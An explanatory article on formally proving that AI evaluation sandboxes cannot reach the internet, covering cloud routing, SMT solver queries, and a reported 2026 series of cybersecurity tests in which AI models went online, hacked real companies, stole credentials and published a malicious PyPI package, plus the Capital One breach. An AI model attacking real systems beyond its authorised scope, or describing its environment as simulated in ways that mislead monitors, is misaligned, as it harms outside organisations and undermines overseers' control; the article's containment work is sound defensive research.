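# Formally verifying that AI evaluation sandboxes cannot reach the open internet

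## What it means to prove that a test environment is sealed

Formally verifying an AI evaluation sandbox means proving mathematically that the isolated environment in which evaluators test an AI model has no route to the open internet. A program translates the environment's settings (its network routes, firewall rules and permissions) into logical formulas. A second program then either proves that no traffic can get out or produces a specific message that would. Cloud providers already analyze their customers' networks this way. The question became pressing for AI testing in 2026, when several environments that were supposed to have no internet access turned out to have it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its cases to a misconfiguration, a setting that permits something its owner did not intend, rather than a software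 flaw.

The models in these tests act as agents. They run commands, execute code they have just written, and send requests over a network, choosing each step themselves. An agent working on an ordinary office machine could accidentally damage a neighbouring system, so evaluators give it a sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes free software for building sandboxes, and its *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a common arrangement. The model runs outside the sandbox, and a controlling program, also outside, takes the model's requests and carries them out inside, so the sandbox only has to contain the effects of the commands.

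Cybersecurity tests depend on the sandbox more than most tests do, because evaluators commonly switch off a released model's classifiers, the filters that detect and block help with hacking. A filter that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out, which is what the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this reason for disabling developers' filters. Anthropic gives the same reason, but adds that the practice is safe only when the containment is adequate. The model usually keeps its safety training, but AISI advises that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside it.

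### The parts of a cloud network

Evaluators often rent their machines from a cloud provider, where a handful of settings determine whether a sandbox can reach the internet. The setting names below are from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and other large providers have close equivalents.

A *virtual network* is a private range of addresses that a customer defines inside the provider's data centres. A *subnet* is a slice of that range, and machines sit in subnets. In the notation 10.0.0.0/16, the first 16 of an address's 32 bits are fixed, which leaves 65,536 addresses. Each subnet has a *route table*, which pairs ranges of destination addresses with the device that should receive the traffic next. That device may be an *internet gateway*, which joins the virtual network to the internet, or a *NAT gateway*. According to AWS's *VPC configuration options*, a NAT gateway lets machines with no public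 address open outbound connections but blocks connections from outside. People call a subnet behind a NAT gateway "private", which is misleading for a sandbox because machines in the subnet can still connect to the internet.

*Firewall rules* filter the traffic that the routes carry. AWS has two main kinds, security groups (attached to a machine) and network access lists (attached to a subnet). Both allow or block traffic based on protocol, address and port (a number that identifies which program on a machine should receive the data). A packet gets out only if a route exists and every set of firewall rules along it allows the packet through.

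AWS's default settings favour connection to the internet. *How Amazon VPC works* explains that every account opened since December 2013 comes with a default virtual network in each region, with an internet gateway and a route that sends outside traffic to it. A machine that someone launches there without naming a subnet can reach the internet immediately. AWS also notes that teams tend to focus on inbound threats and often leave *egress*, the traffic going out, open so that applications do not break. Traffic can also leave in less obvious ways. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has its own routes, which an administrator may forget after closing the IPv4 ones, and peering connections and transit gateways join one virtual network to others.

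On AWS, *name resolution*, the lookup that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address, goes through a resolver that AWS runs. AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* states that this resolver answers queries for public names even in a virtual network with no internet gateway and no route to the internet, and that security groups and network access lists do not apply to these queries. A lookup can reach a server that belongs to the name's owner, and AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* warns that lookups can carry data out. It describes a separate filter that can restrict lookups to a list of approved domains, but the filter lets everything through until someone adds a blocking rule.

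A *private service endpoint* connects a virtual network to one of the provider's own services, such as file storage, with no internet gateway or NAT device in between. Requests to that service are subject to *access policies*, rules that define which identity may perform which action on which resource. The sender proves its identity with credentials. The provider grants the request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does, so a policy's effect depends on all its statements together.

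### Trying, watching and proving

The most direct way to check a boundary is to try actions it should block. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) required a fixed list of forbidden actions to fail before an experiment could start. For agent-submitted code, these included writing files, starting processes and opening connections over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments in which agents rebuild existing software, probes its permission boundary under the agent's own identity before each run, and a failed isolation check voids the run. Its Ubuntu, macOS and Windows versions filter outgoing traffic, but its Android version has no attested packet filter yet and relies on offline dependencies and stripped credentials.

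Checks like these take little effort and catch gross errors, but they cannot cover every case. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes a simplified packet by five numbers: a protocol (8 bits), a source and a destination address (32 bits each), and a source and a destination port (16 bits each). That makes 104 bits, or $2^{104} \approx 2 \times 10^{31}$ different packets. Even if a tester fixes the sending machine, tests only TCP and ignores the source port, there are still $2^{48}$ pairs of destination address and port, which would take about nine years to test at a million probes a second. Including the source port raises that to over half a million years. These figures are for IPv4, and IPv6 would take far longer because each address has 128 bits.

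Firewall rules treat whole ranges of addresses alike, so one probe per range would be enough to test them. But to find where the ranges begin and end, the tester has to analyze the routes and rules, which is already most of what a proof requires. A tester who guesses will try a few well-known websites on the usual port and miss a forgotten peering connection. Failed probes are also ambiguous, because the firewall may have stopped the packet or the machine at the other end may have been down.

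Monitoring has an advantage over both probes and proofs because it can catch things that nobody thought to forbid. But it can detect traffic only once it has started to flow, and someone or something then has to recognise it. In AISI's own incident, general security monitoring picked up the traffic only after the fact. Reviewing records afterwards can also miss things. Anthropic later reported that its first search through about 141,000 test transcripts had missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

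A proof is based on the configuration, so it can be done before the first run and without any traffic. It covers every packet in its model of the system at once, but it doesn't test the system itself. Even a narrow probe tests the actual machines, including whatever the model leaves out, so it makes sense to keep running probes after a proof succeeds.

### The property, and how a solver settles it

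To prove anything, the evaluator first needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what must never happen. Let $C$ be the configuration, $A$ the set of machines on which agents run commands, and $D$ the set of destinations they may contact. Write $\mathrm{Reach}_C(a,d,p)$ for the claim that under $C$ the packet $p$ can travel from machine $a$ to destination $d$. The egress property is then

$$\forall a \in A,\ \forall d \notin D,\ \forall p:\quad \neg\,\mathrm{Reach}_C(a,d,p).$$

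In words: no agent machine can get any packet to any destination off the list.

Most of the claim's content is in $\mathrm{Reach}_C$. Backes and colleagues build theirs from a snapshot of the particular network, with its subnets, routes and rules, and a general description of how the provider's components behave. Experts write this description once, and it covers such things as how a route table directs traffic and in which order a firewall applies its rules. Their tool combines the snapshot, the description and the question into a single formula.

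The program that handles the formula is an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"). It takes a formula with unknowns in it and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. A solver is good at finding things, so the trick is to ask it for a violation. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) sets out this logic for network checks. To show that a condition holds in all cases, one hands the solver the condition's negation. For the egress property the negation is

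$$\exists a \in A,\ \exists d \notin D,\ \exists p:\quad \mathrm{Reach}_C(a,d,p).$$

If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns a *counterexample* consisting of a specific machine, address and packet that violate the property. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists in the model, and the property is proved.

A toy case shows why the solver does not need to try addresses one by one. Take a machine whose firewall admits outgoing traffic to port 443 only. Its route table has two entries: traffic for 10.0.0.0/16 stays inside the virtual network, and everything else goes to a NAT gateway that leads to the internet. The permitted destinations are the addresses in 10.0.0.0/16. A violating packet would have to satisfy

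$$\underbrace{\text{port} = 443}_{\text{firewall}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{(d \in 10.0.0.0/16 \;\vee\; d \notin 10.0.0.0/16)}_{\text{routes}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{d \notin 10.0.0.0/16}_{\text{violation}}.$$

This formula is satisfiable, for example by $d = 203.0.113.9$ with port 443. Deleting the route to the NAT gateway shrinks the middle part to $d \in 10.0.0.0/16$, which contradicts the last part for every $d$. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", and this result holds for all four billion addresses even though the solver checked none of them individually. Real formulas have thousands of clauses and their contradictions are much harder to find, but the principle is the same.

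Solver-based checkers return one counterexample per call, as *Delta-net* (2017) points out, so an engineer repeatedly closes the path it shows and reruns the check until no counterexample is left. If the solver runs out of time, the check proves nothing either way, and a cautious operator treats it as a failure.

### Four claims inside the word "sealed"

The egress property concerns packets and addresses, but "sealed" ordinarily means more than that. AISI's sandboxing guidance classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model gets, the host machine, and the network. For proofs, it helps to divide the claims slightly differently, by the kind of evidence that could settle each one.

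*Network paths* are the subject of the formula above, and routes and firewall rules settle it.

*Identities and credentials* need their own check. Suppose a sandbox has no internet route but does have a private storage endpoint, and the agent's credentials let it write to a publicly readable folder. Data can then leave through that folder even though the network proof is still correct. Ruling this out requires checking the access policies. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox removes part of the problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

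*Host isolation* is the claim that the agent stays on the machine where the network model places it. Many sandboxes run their commands in containers, lightweight packages that share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. If a flaw in the kernel let the agent take over the host, the agent could send traffic from a machine outside $A$, which the egress property does not cover. Settings cannot rule out such a flaw, so the proof would have to be about the kernel's code.

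A proof about which addresses are reachable also doesn't cover the *behaviour of allowed services*, meaning what the machines in $D$ do with the requests they get. Anthropic's engineers had thought of their list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. They now suggest treating it as a grant of capabilities, after data left through an approved service while the sandbox worked as designed. The agent can use every function of a permitted service unless something else restricts it.

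A sandbox is sealed in the everyday sense only if all four claims hold, and each can fail while the other three are true.

### Soundness, specification and the trusted base

An analysis is *sound* if, whenever it finds no path to the internet, the real network has none. This requires the model to include everything the real network can do. The model may also include behavior the real network lacks, which can cause false alarms. These waste engineers' time but don't cause the analysis to miss a real path.

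Soundness is hard to get because nobody has a complete written account of how networks behave. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had AI coding agents extend a solver-based verifier and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference (an established simulator for some features, emulated routers for others). On one feature, the agents first followed the published standard for choosing between competing routes, and only the comparison revealed that the reference used a different order. The researchers concede that passing such tests is weaker than a proof, but note that hand-written models do not come with proofs either. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) systematically tested several network verifiers and found multiple new bugs in each one's network models. Such bugs can make a verifier report errors that do not exist or, worse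 for a sandbox, miss real ones.

Even when the model is correct, a proof about "every packet" covers only the packets that the model can represent. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* describes the limits of a tool that checks paths from the configuration without sending packets. The tool analyzes only IPv4 addresses, even when a machine also has an IPv6 address, so a sandbox with an open IPv6 route could pass the check. It also does not support firewall rules that filter by domain name, and it does not report connections that arise from traffic mirroring, which copies packets to a monitoring system.

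The specification can also be wrong, and a solver cannot detect the error. If someone enters the whole company network in $D$, the check succeeds even though the agent can reach the payroll server. If someone adds a machine for agents and forgets to list it in $A$, the proof does not cover that machine.

A proof's *trusted base* is everything it assumes without proving. For the egress property, this includes the experts' account of how the provider's components behave, the provider's hardware and software (which must enforce the settings as documented), and the snapshot, which must still match the live configuration. It also includes the solver, since solvers have had bugs that made them give wrong answers. Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by putting the values back into the formula, but there is no comparable check for an "unsatisfiable" answer unless the solver also writes out its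 proof for a second program to check.

One proof can rely on an assumption that another proof establishes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves limits on what an agent can do to a protected system when all its requests pass through a gate called the Airlock. The proof assumes, among other things, that nothing else the agent does, over any channel, affects that system. To meet this assumption, the paper's standard approach is a sandbox with no network route except, where the contract allows it, to the model's provider. Proving the egress property would verify the network part of the assumption.

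### The example environment

The running example is a small environment that resembles the starting point of an experiment in AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* In that experiment, the institute blocked all external network access except internal proxies to the model's API, the interface programs use to send it requests. In this setup, the agent program runs inside the sandbox, so it has to call its model over the network.

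| Part | Address | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent subnet | 10.0.1.0/24 | Containers in which agents run commands; these form the set $A$ |
| Model gateway | 10.0.2.10 | Forwards requests to the model's API and holds the API key |
| Package mirror | 10.0.2.20 | Supplies software packages, which it fetches from public registries |
| Storage endpoint | 10.0.2.30 | Private connection to the provider's storage service |
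| Name resolver | 10.0.0.2 | Answers lookups for the names of the three services above and refuses all others |

The virtual network covers 10.0.0.0/16 and uses no IPv6, peering or transit gateway. The agent subnet's route table has a single entry, which keeps traffic for that range inside the network. The firewall on each container allows outgoing TCP traffic on port 443 to the three service addresses and nothing else, so agents cannot contact one another directly. $D$ must also include the resolver, because firewall rules do not apply to DNS lookups. This gives $D = \{10.0.2.10,\ 10.0.2.20,\ 10.0.2.30,\ 10.0.0.2\}$.

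The model gateway and the package mirror need internet access to work, so they sit in a service subnet, 10.0.2.0/24, whose route table has a route to the internet through a NAT gateway. The containers share one identity, agent-role, whose access policy lets it read from one storage folder, eval-tasks, and write to another, eval-results.

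## The evaluations that were online when the models were told they were offline

Agents in the example environment cannot reach the internet because their subnet has no route to it. In 2026 Irregular, a testing company, ran cybersecurity tests in which a route to the internet was left open. During the tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google went online without needing a software flaw to get out, and broke into the systems of real organisations.

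### What the models did with the connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompts that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only after this disclosure, Anthropic began searching its transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during each run. It started the search on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gone online. The incidents involved six runs and three fictional scenarios.

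In the most damaging scenario, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. In the remaining scenario, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

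A fourth incident, from January 2026, became known in August. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator that is investigating the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

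The other developers have published less. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain and the model exploited the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular. Meta's unreleased model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability and changed a website's database during a test in early July, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). An Irregular spokesperson told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports.

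### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding

Anthropic blames the open route on both a misconfiguration that left the machines online and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. These are different failures. If Irregular meant to close the route and didn't, its settings were wrong, but if the two companies had different ideas about whether the route should be closed, the settings may have been what the person who made them wanted.

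OpenAI's account suggests that the cause was a wrong setting, since it says the tests were "intended to be isolated" and a misconfiguration gave them internet access. The cause is less clear from Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August. Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can lose realism. Its lessons include a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with the client, to prevent misunderstandings.

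Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a plainer explanation at a conference on 3 November. According to EconoTimes, he told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem that day, and he also cited time pressures. This sounds like a wrong setting, since controls existed and nobody applied them. But it leaves open whether the person who launched the tests knew they were supposed to be offline. Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose, so that person could not simply have assumed it.

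Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count is lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Both rates count only runs in which a model did something harmful with the connection. Every run in an affected environment had the connection, including runs where the model found its flag without using it, and Irregular doesn't give the total number of these runs. A safety check should focus on that total, because whether an open route leads to harm depends on the model, and newer models may use it more or less often.

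Security specialists criticized the August post. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects to Irregular's claim that its clients' disclosures were not materially separate incidents because they had one underlying cause. Incidents with the same cause can still be separate. Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count of three. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in something the scenarios had in common, such as a shared network template, and fixing one scenario would not have been enough.

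Woodward also found three explanations for the matching name: staff overlooked the real domain, the domain was too obscure to find, or someone may have registered it after Irregular designed the test. Irregular proposes to recheck names before each run, which would address only the last explanation. More broadly, Woodward complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post, which gave no dates and no criteria for judging the fixes.

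People also disagree about how hard the problem was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models offline during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Omer Nevo, Irregular's technology chief, told Globes (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026) that neither the scientific community nor industry currently has the answers. Nevo's view is reasonable for agents that find unknown flaws in their sandboxes. Mittelsteadt seems right about sandboxes with an open route to the internet, and Irregular largely concedes this in its own post, where it says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

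### Whether Google's case had the same cause

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three companies during a test in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the companies' websites for part of the authorised test environment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gemini guessed passwords in one run and used exposed credentials in two others. Google says the model stopped each time after recognising that the systems were real, and does not consider the behaviour misaligned.

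Irregular ran this test too, and the cause was probably the same. The incident happened between the first of Anthropic's later incidents, in April, and Meta's, in July. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes it to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. An open route to the internet would explain all three wrong targets, whereas a coincidence of names is unlikely to explain more than one.

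The evidence is thinner than for the other developers, though. Xinhua's explanation of the open route comes from Irregular's earlier post, which does not name Google. Adkins's quoted remarks mention changes to testing procedures but give no technical cause. Irregular alerted Google in late July, and Google made nothing public until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Senjo M R (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*. Yet Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its post to follow public comments from all relevant customers. Either it did not count Google's case as the same issue, or it did not wait for all the customers involved. Earlier that month, its spokesperson had declined to say whether the problem affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

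### What a verifier would have reported

An open route to the internet is about the easiest violation a solver can be asked to find. Let $I$ be the set of addresses outside the example environment's virtual network, 10.0.0.0/16. The requirement "no internet" is then the egress property with $d \in I$ in place of $d \notin D$. It is weaker than the full property, because it ignores what agents can reach inside the network. To get out, a packet needs both a route and a firewall that lets it through:

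$$\mathrm{Reach}_C(a,d,p) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Route}_C(a,d) \wedge \mathrm{Allow}_C(a,d,p).$$

In the example environment, either control alone is enough to block the open internet. The route table covers only 10.0.0.0/16, and the firewall permits only three addresses, all in that range.

Suppose an engineer copies the environment for a new test. The copy's agent subnet has an extra route that sends all other traffic to the NAT gateway, and its firewall allows all outbound traffic. (Irregular has not published its settings, so this is only an illustration.) The solver returns a counterexample, such as a packet from the container at 10.0.1.15 to port 443 at 203.0.113.9. If the launch script is set to stop on any counterexample, the test doesn't run.

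Suppose the engineer then restores the firewall but forgets to remove the route. The solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable", because no packet can get out. But the firewall is now the only control left, and the next mistake in it will put the agents online. The engineer can detect this by dropping the $\mathrm{Allow}$ condition and checking whether $\mathrm{Route}$ alone would let a packet out. The solver then returns "satisfiable". A tester using a probe would have to switch off the firewall to learn the same thing.

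Although the proof has advantages over a probe, a simple probe would have been enough to expose the open route in Irregular's tests. One attempt to load a public web page from inside each environment would very likely have succeeded, and that should have stopped the test. Someone needed to decide that the environment had to be offline and allow the launch only if it was.

### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

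Suppose Irregular had used a verifier, and its engineers had written the specification on their own. They sometimes allow internet access deliberately, so they might have worried mainly about agents reaching another client's environment. Say that environment occupies 10.1.0.0/16. The engineers would then ask the solver for a packet that reaches it. In the hurried copy, with its open route and open firewall, a packet can arrive either inside the virtual network or at a public address. A violation would have to satisfy

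$$\underbrace{(d \in 10.0.0.0/16 \;\vee\; d \text{ is public})}_{\text{where packets can arrive}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{d \in 10.1.0.0/16}_{\text{violation}}.$$

Addresses beginning with 10 are private, and the public internet doesn't route traffic to them. The two ranges don't overlap either, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The proof is correct, and the engineers can truthfully report that they have verified the environment's isolation. But a client who thinks isolation means "no internet" will now be more confident that the agents are offline, when they are actually online.

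The general problem is that a more permissive specification is easier to prove. Write $\mathrm{Safe}(C,D)$ for the claim that under configuration $C$ agents can reach only destinations in $D$. Then

$$D \subseteq D' \;\Longrightarrow\; \bigl(\mathrm{Safe}(C,D) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(C,D')\bigr).$$

If $D'$ contains every address, $\mathrm{Safe}(C,D')$ holds for every configuration $C$. A client therefore learns almost nothing from the word "verified" without also seeing the list of permitted destinations.

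Two companies can use the same kind of solver to find out whether they agree. Let $D_L$ be the destinations the AI lab thinks it has permitted and $D_T$ the testing company's list. The question is whether

$$\exists d:\quad d \in D_T \;\wedge\; d \notin D_L.$$

In the example, 203.0.113.9 satisfies this formula because the testing company permits it and the lab does not. The comparison requires written lists from both companies but no configuration, so they can do it before anyone builds the environment. It could have exposed the misunderstanding Anthropic describes, which checking the settings against Irregular's list alone might have missed.

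The published accounts show the words "no internet access" only in the prompts, which were given to the models, and the models had no control over the settings. It would be safer to store the decision once and generate both the prompt and the specification from it, so that the prompt cannot contradict the network check. If the record marks a test as offline, the launch program would tell the model so and start the test only after the "no internet" proof succeeds.

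Formally verifying the sandbox's isolation would also make the prompt more trustworthy. Anthropic notes that Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise after reading that it had no internet access, and that a truthful prompt might have changed its behaviour. The false statement gave Claude a reason to dismiss the evidence that its targets were real.

Irregular's argument for realism is compatible with this, because a specification can allow a particular test to use particular internet services, and the two companies can agree on that exception. The difficulty with such tests is what an agent may do once it has legitimate access, as the UK AI Security Institute later discovered in its own evaluations. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access entirely and did not plan to restore it until it had a new containment process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor.

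OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope and sets expectations for isolation with outside testers, and Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A written agreement on these points is a good starting point for a specification, but someone still has to translate it into addresses and ports. "Isolated" could mean no internet access, no access to other clients, or both, and the solver's input has to specify which.

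### Why the transcripts gave so little warning

The review began on 23 July, about six months after the January incident. Anthropic's models had also been online in April, Google's in May and Meta's in early July. All of these runs left logs, but reading logs is a poor way to find an open route to the internet.

The incidents were rare, for one thing. Suppose an Anthropic employee had picked 500 of the 141,006 transcripts at random and read every word. The chance of picking at least one of the six harmful runs would have been about

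$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{500}{141{,}006}\right)^{6} \approx 2\%.$$

For a 95% chance, the employee would have had to read about 55,000 long transcripts. The harmful runs each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says the incidents usually began late, often after hundreds of turns.

Software can read faster, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a real attack from a simulated one. Irregular points out that ordinary security monitors raise alarms constantly during a hacking test, because the model is supposed to attack things. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling a testing service.

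A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested its newer after-the-fact monitors on the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI case because the model repeatedly described its environment as simulated and the monitors treated that description as true. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

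Network logs would have been a better place to look. If an environment is supposed to be offline, any connection to a public address is a violation, regardless of the model's reasoning or whether the traffic looks like an attack. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that experts quoted by CNBC said monitoring could have detected the internet connection in time to stop the experiment. They are right, but a monitor needs the same specification as a proof does. It won't flag a connection to a public address as a violation unless someone has specified that the environment should be offline.

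### What a check before each run would have changed

Anthropic concluded that carefully validating every internet access path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. According to Lahav, the controls were missing from the configuration, so the fault should have been visible at launch. A check that the sandbox had no internet access would have failed before the January run, and the engineers could have closed the route then. Lahav says Irregular took no more than a day to fix the problem once it knew about it.

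The check would have had to be automatic. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations across several models, with different parameters for different experiments. Someone working to that deadline may skip a manual review or assume that the last environment's settings still apply. A program that blocks unchecked environments from launching would catch both mistakes. It also needs to run on every variant, because network settings may differ between experiments.

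An automatic check would also have left a useful record. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it did not cover all the runs that had internet access. If each run were stored with its network settings, the specification and the solver's answer, an investigator could find every affected run with a simple query. The client could rerun the solver on the same files to check the result. That would partly answer Woodward's complaint, although outsiders would still depend on the companies to publish something.

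Such a record is only as complete as the inventory it is based on. If an engineer starts a machine without using the usual launch program, it may appear in neither the proof nor the search. When a run lasts more than a day, someone could also change a setting after the check has passed, so a result from the start may no longer hold at the end.

The proof would not have changed the models. In a properly sealed sandbox, they would have made the same attempts, but their packets would not have reached the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it has withdrawn its early suggestion that the models simply mistook real systems for simulated ones. It now describes their reasoning as biased towards whatever let them continue, and some of their conduct as reckless. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario in a simulation,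 Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

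## The Capital One breach and what the data say about cloud misconfiguration

The open route in Irregular's tests was a single fault that a solver could have found with one query. The 2019 breach of Capital One, a large US bank that had moved most of its systems to AWS, involved several faults. An outsider got past a misconfigured firewall, obtained credentials with more access than the firewall seems to have needed, and copied personal data on about 106 million people. Prosecutors, a bank regulator and academics have published accounts of the breach, so we can check which faults were visible in the settings.

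### What happened at Capital One

The component that failed was a *web application firewall*. Unlike ordinary firewall rules, this program inspects the content of web requests before a website acts on them. The indictment, *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (Department of Justice, 2021), describes how Thompson wrote programs to scan one cloud provider's customers for web application firewalls that let outside commands reach the server. Those commands returned credentials for *roles*, the identities that customers assign to machines and staff. Some roles had permission to list and copy the customer's stored data, and Thompson copied it to a server at home. According to the indictment, there were more than 30 victims, including a state agency and a university, and Thompson also used some of their servers to mine cryptocurrency. A court had convicted Thompson by June 2022, according to a note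 from the law firm Willkie, *DOJ announces conviction of former tech worker responsible for cyberattack* (2022).

An intruder breached Capital One on 22 and 23 March 2019, but the bank only found out in July, when a stranger e-mailed to say that its data was on a public website. The bank's logs had recorded the access, but Neto, Madnick and colleagues conclude in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* that its monitoring neither blocked the copying nor raised an alert afterwards.

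AWS and two US senators disagreed about who was to blame. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, pointed to a configuration error in a firewall that Capital One had installed, made worse by permissions that were "likely broader than intended". Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote that tricking a server into sending requests on an outsider's behalf was a well-known type of attack. Google and Microsoft had built in protection against it in 2013 and 2017 respectively, and AWS had not. *Wyden and Warren to FTC* therefore assigns AWS some of the responsibility. AWS called the senators' letter baseless and said the intruder could have used other methods. Both sides may have a point, because a customer can get a setting wrong and the provider's design can make that mistake more dangerous.

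The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had no effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud in about 2015, well before the attack, and that its network controls, data loss protection and alert handling were inadequate. It also found that internal audit missed numerous weaknesses and that the board did not hold managers to account for some of the concerns audit did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. One of its executives had earlier said, in an AWS case study quoted by Neto and colleagues, that the bank built a risk framework for the cloud before moving anything there.

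### Which faults were visible in the settings

A solver could have found the excess permissions. Let $B$ be the set of *buckets*, AWS's term for top-level storage folders, that the firewall needed to read. The question is whether

$$\exists b \notin B:\quad \mathrm{Read}_C(\text{firewall-role},\ b).$$

Neto and colleagues report that the stolen credentials gave access to more than 700 buckets. If the firewall needed none of them, every bucket the role could read was a counterexample. The query needs only the access policies and $B$, so the bank could have run it at any time before the theft, but a bank with hundreds of buckets has to write down such a set for each role. Schmidt's "likely" reflects this difficulty, because AWS could see the role's permissions but only Capital One knew which ones it had intended.

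Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but said that the intruder's access had also made it possible to decrypt the data. The fullest academic analysis is *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (Khan, Kabanov and colleagues, 2023). Doppler, a software company, summarises it in *Understanding cybersecurity at multiple levels* (2025), which explains that the same role had permission both to read the data and to decrypt it. A policy query could have shown that one identity held both permissions.

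The other query is whether the role's credentials worked from outside the bank's network. A storage service generally accepts requests from anyone with valid credentials unless a policy restricts where requests may come from. In this case, the data ended up on a server in Thompson's home. An egress proof for the firewall's subnet would not have ruled out copying data directly from the storage service to an outside machine, because that traffic never passes through the subnet.

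The firewall fault is harder for a solver to catch. The server was on the public internet because customers had to reach it, so a reachability query would have returned "reachable", which was correct and intended. The harmful requests differed from ordinary ones in their content, but the two can look the same in a model that describes a packet by five numbers. In principle, someone could model the firewall product's own rules and check those, but this would require a separate model of web requests. Neto and colleagues suggest regular vulnerability scans, a kind of probe, for this fault.

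A solver also would not have flagged the way the server obtained its credentials. Neto and colleagues describe the AWS service that issued them as a default part of the platform, so a verifier's description of AWS would treat it as normal behaviour. The senators objected to this design, but a proof that takes the design as given can't show that it is risky.

Configuration queries would not have fixed the remaining faults, which were human failures such as not reading the logs or not acting on an audit finding. According to Doppler's summary, Khan and colleagues also fault the bank for having no direct channel between its head of information security and its board.

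These accounts benefit from hindsight. Neto and colleagues list 61 points (with some repetition) at which a recognised security control might have interrupted the attack, and relied partly on job advertisements to work out which security framework the bank followed. A list that long will include some missing controls at almost any company, and it doesn't show which one would have been enough. The argument for a narrower role is more specific, because if the firewall's role could not read customer data, its credentials could not have been used to copy it. The intruder could still have run commands on the server, which was enough to mine cryptocurrency on other victims' machines.

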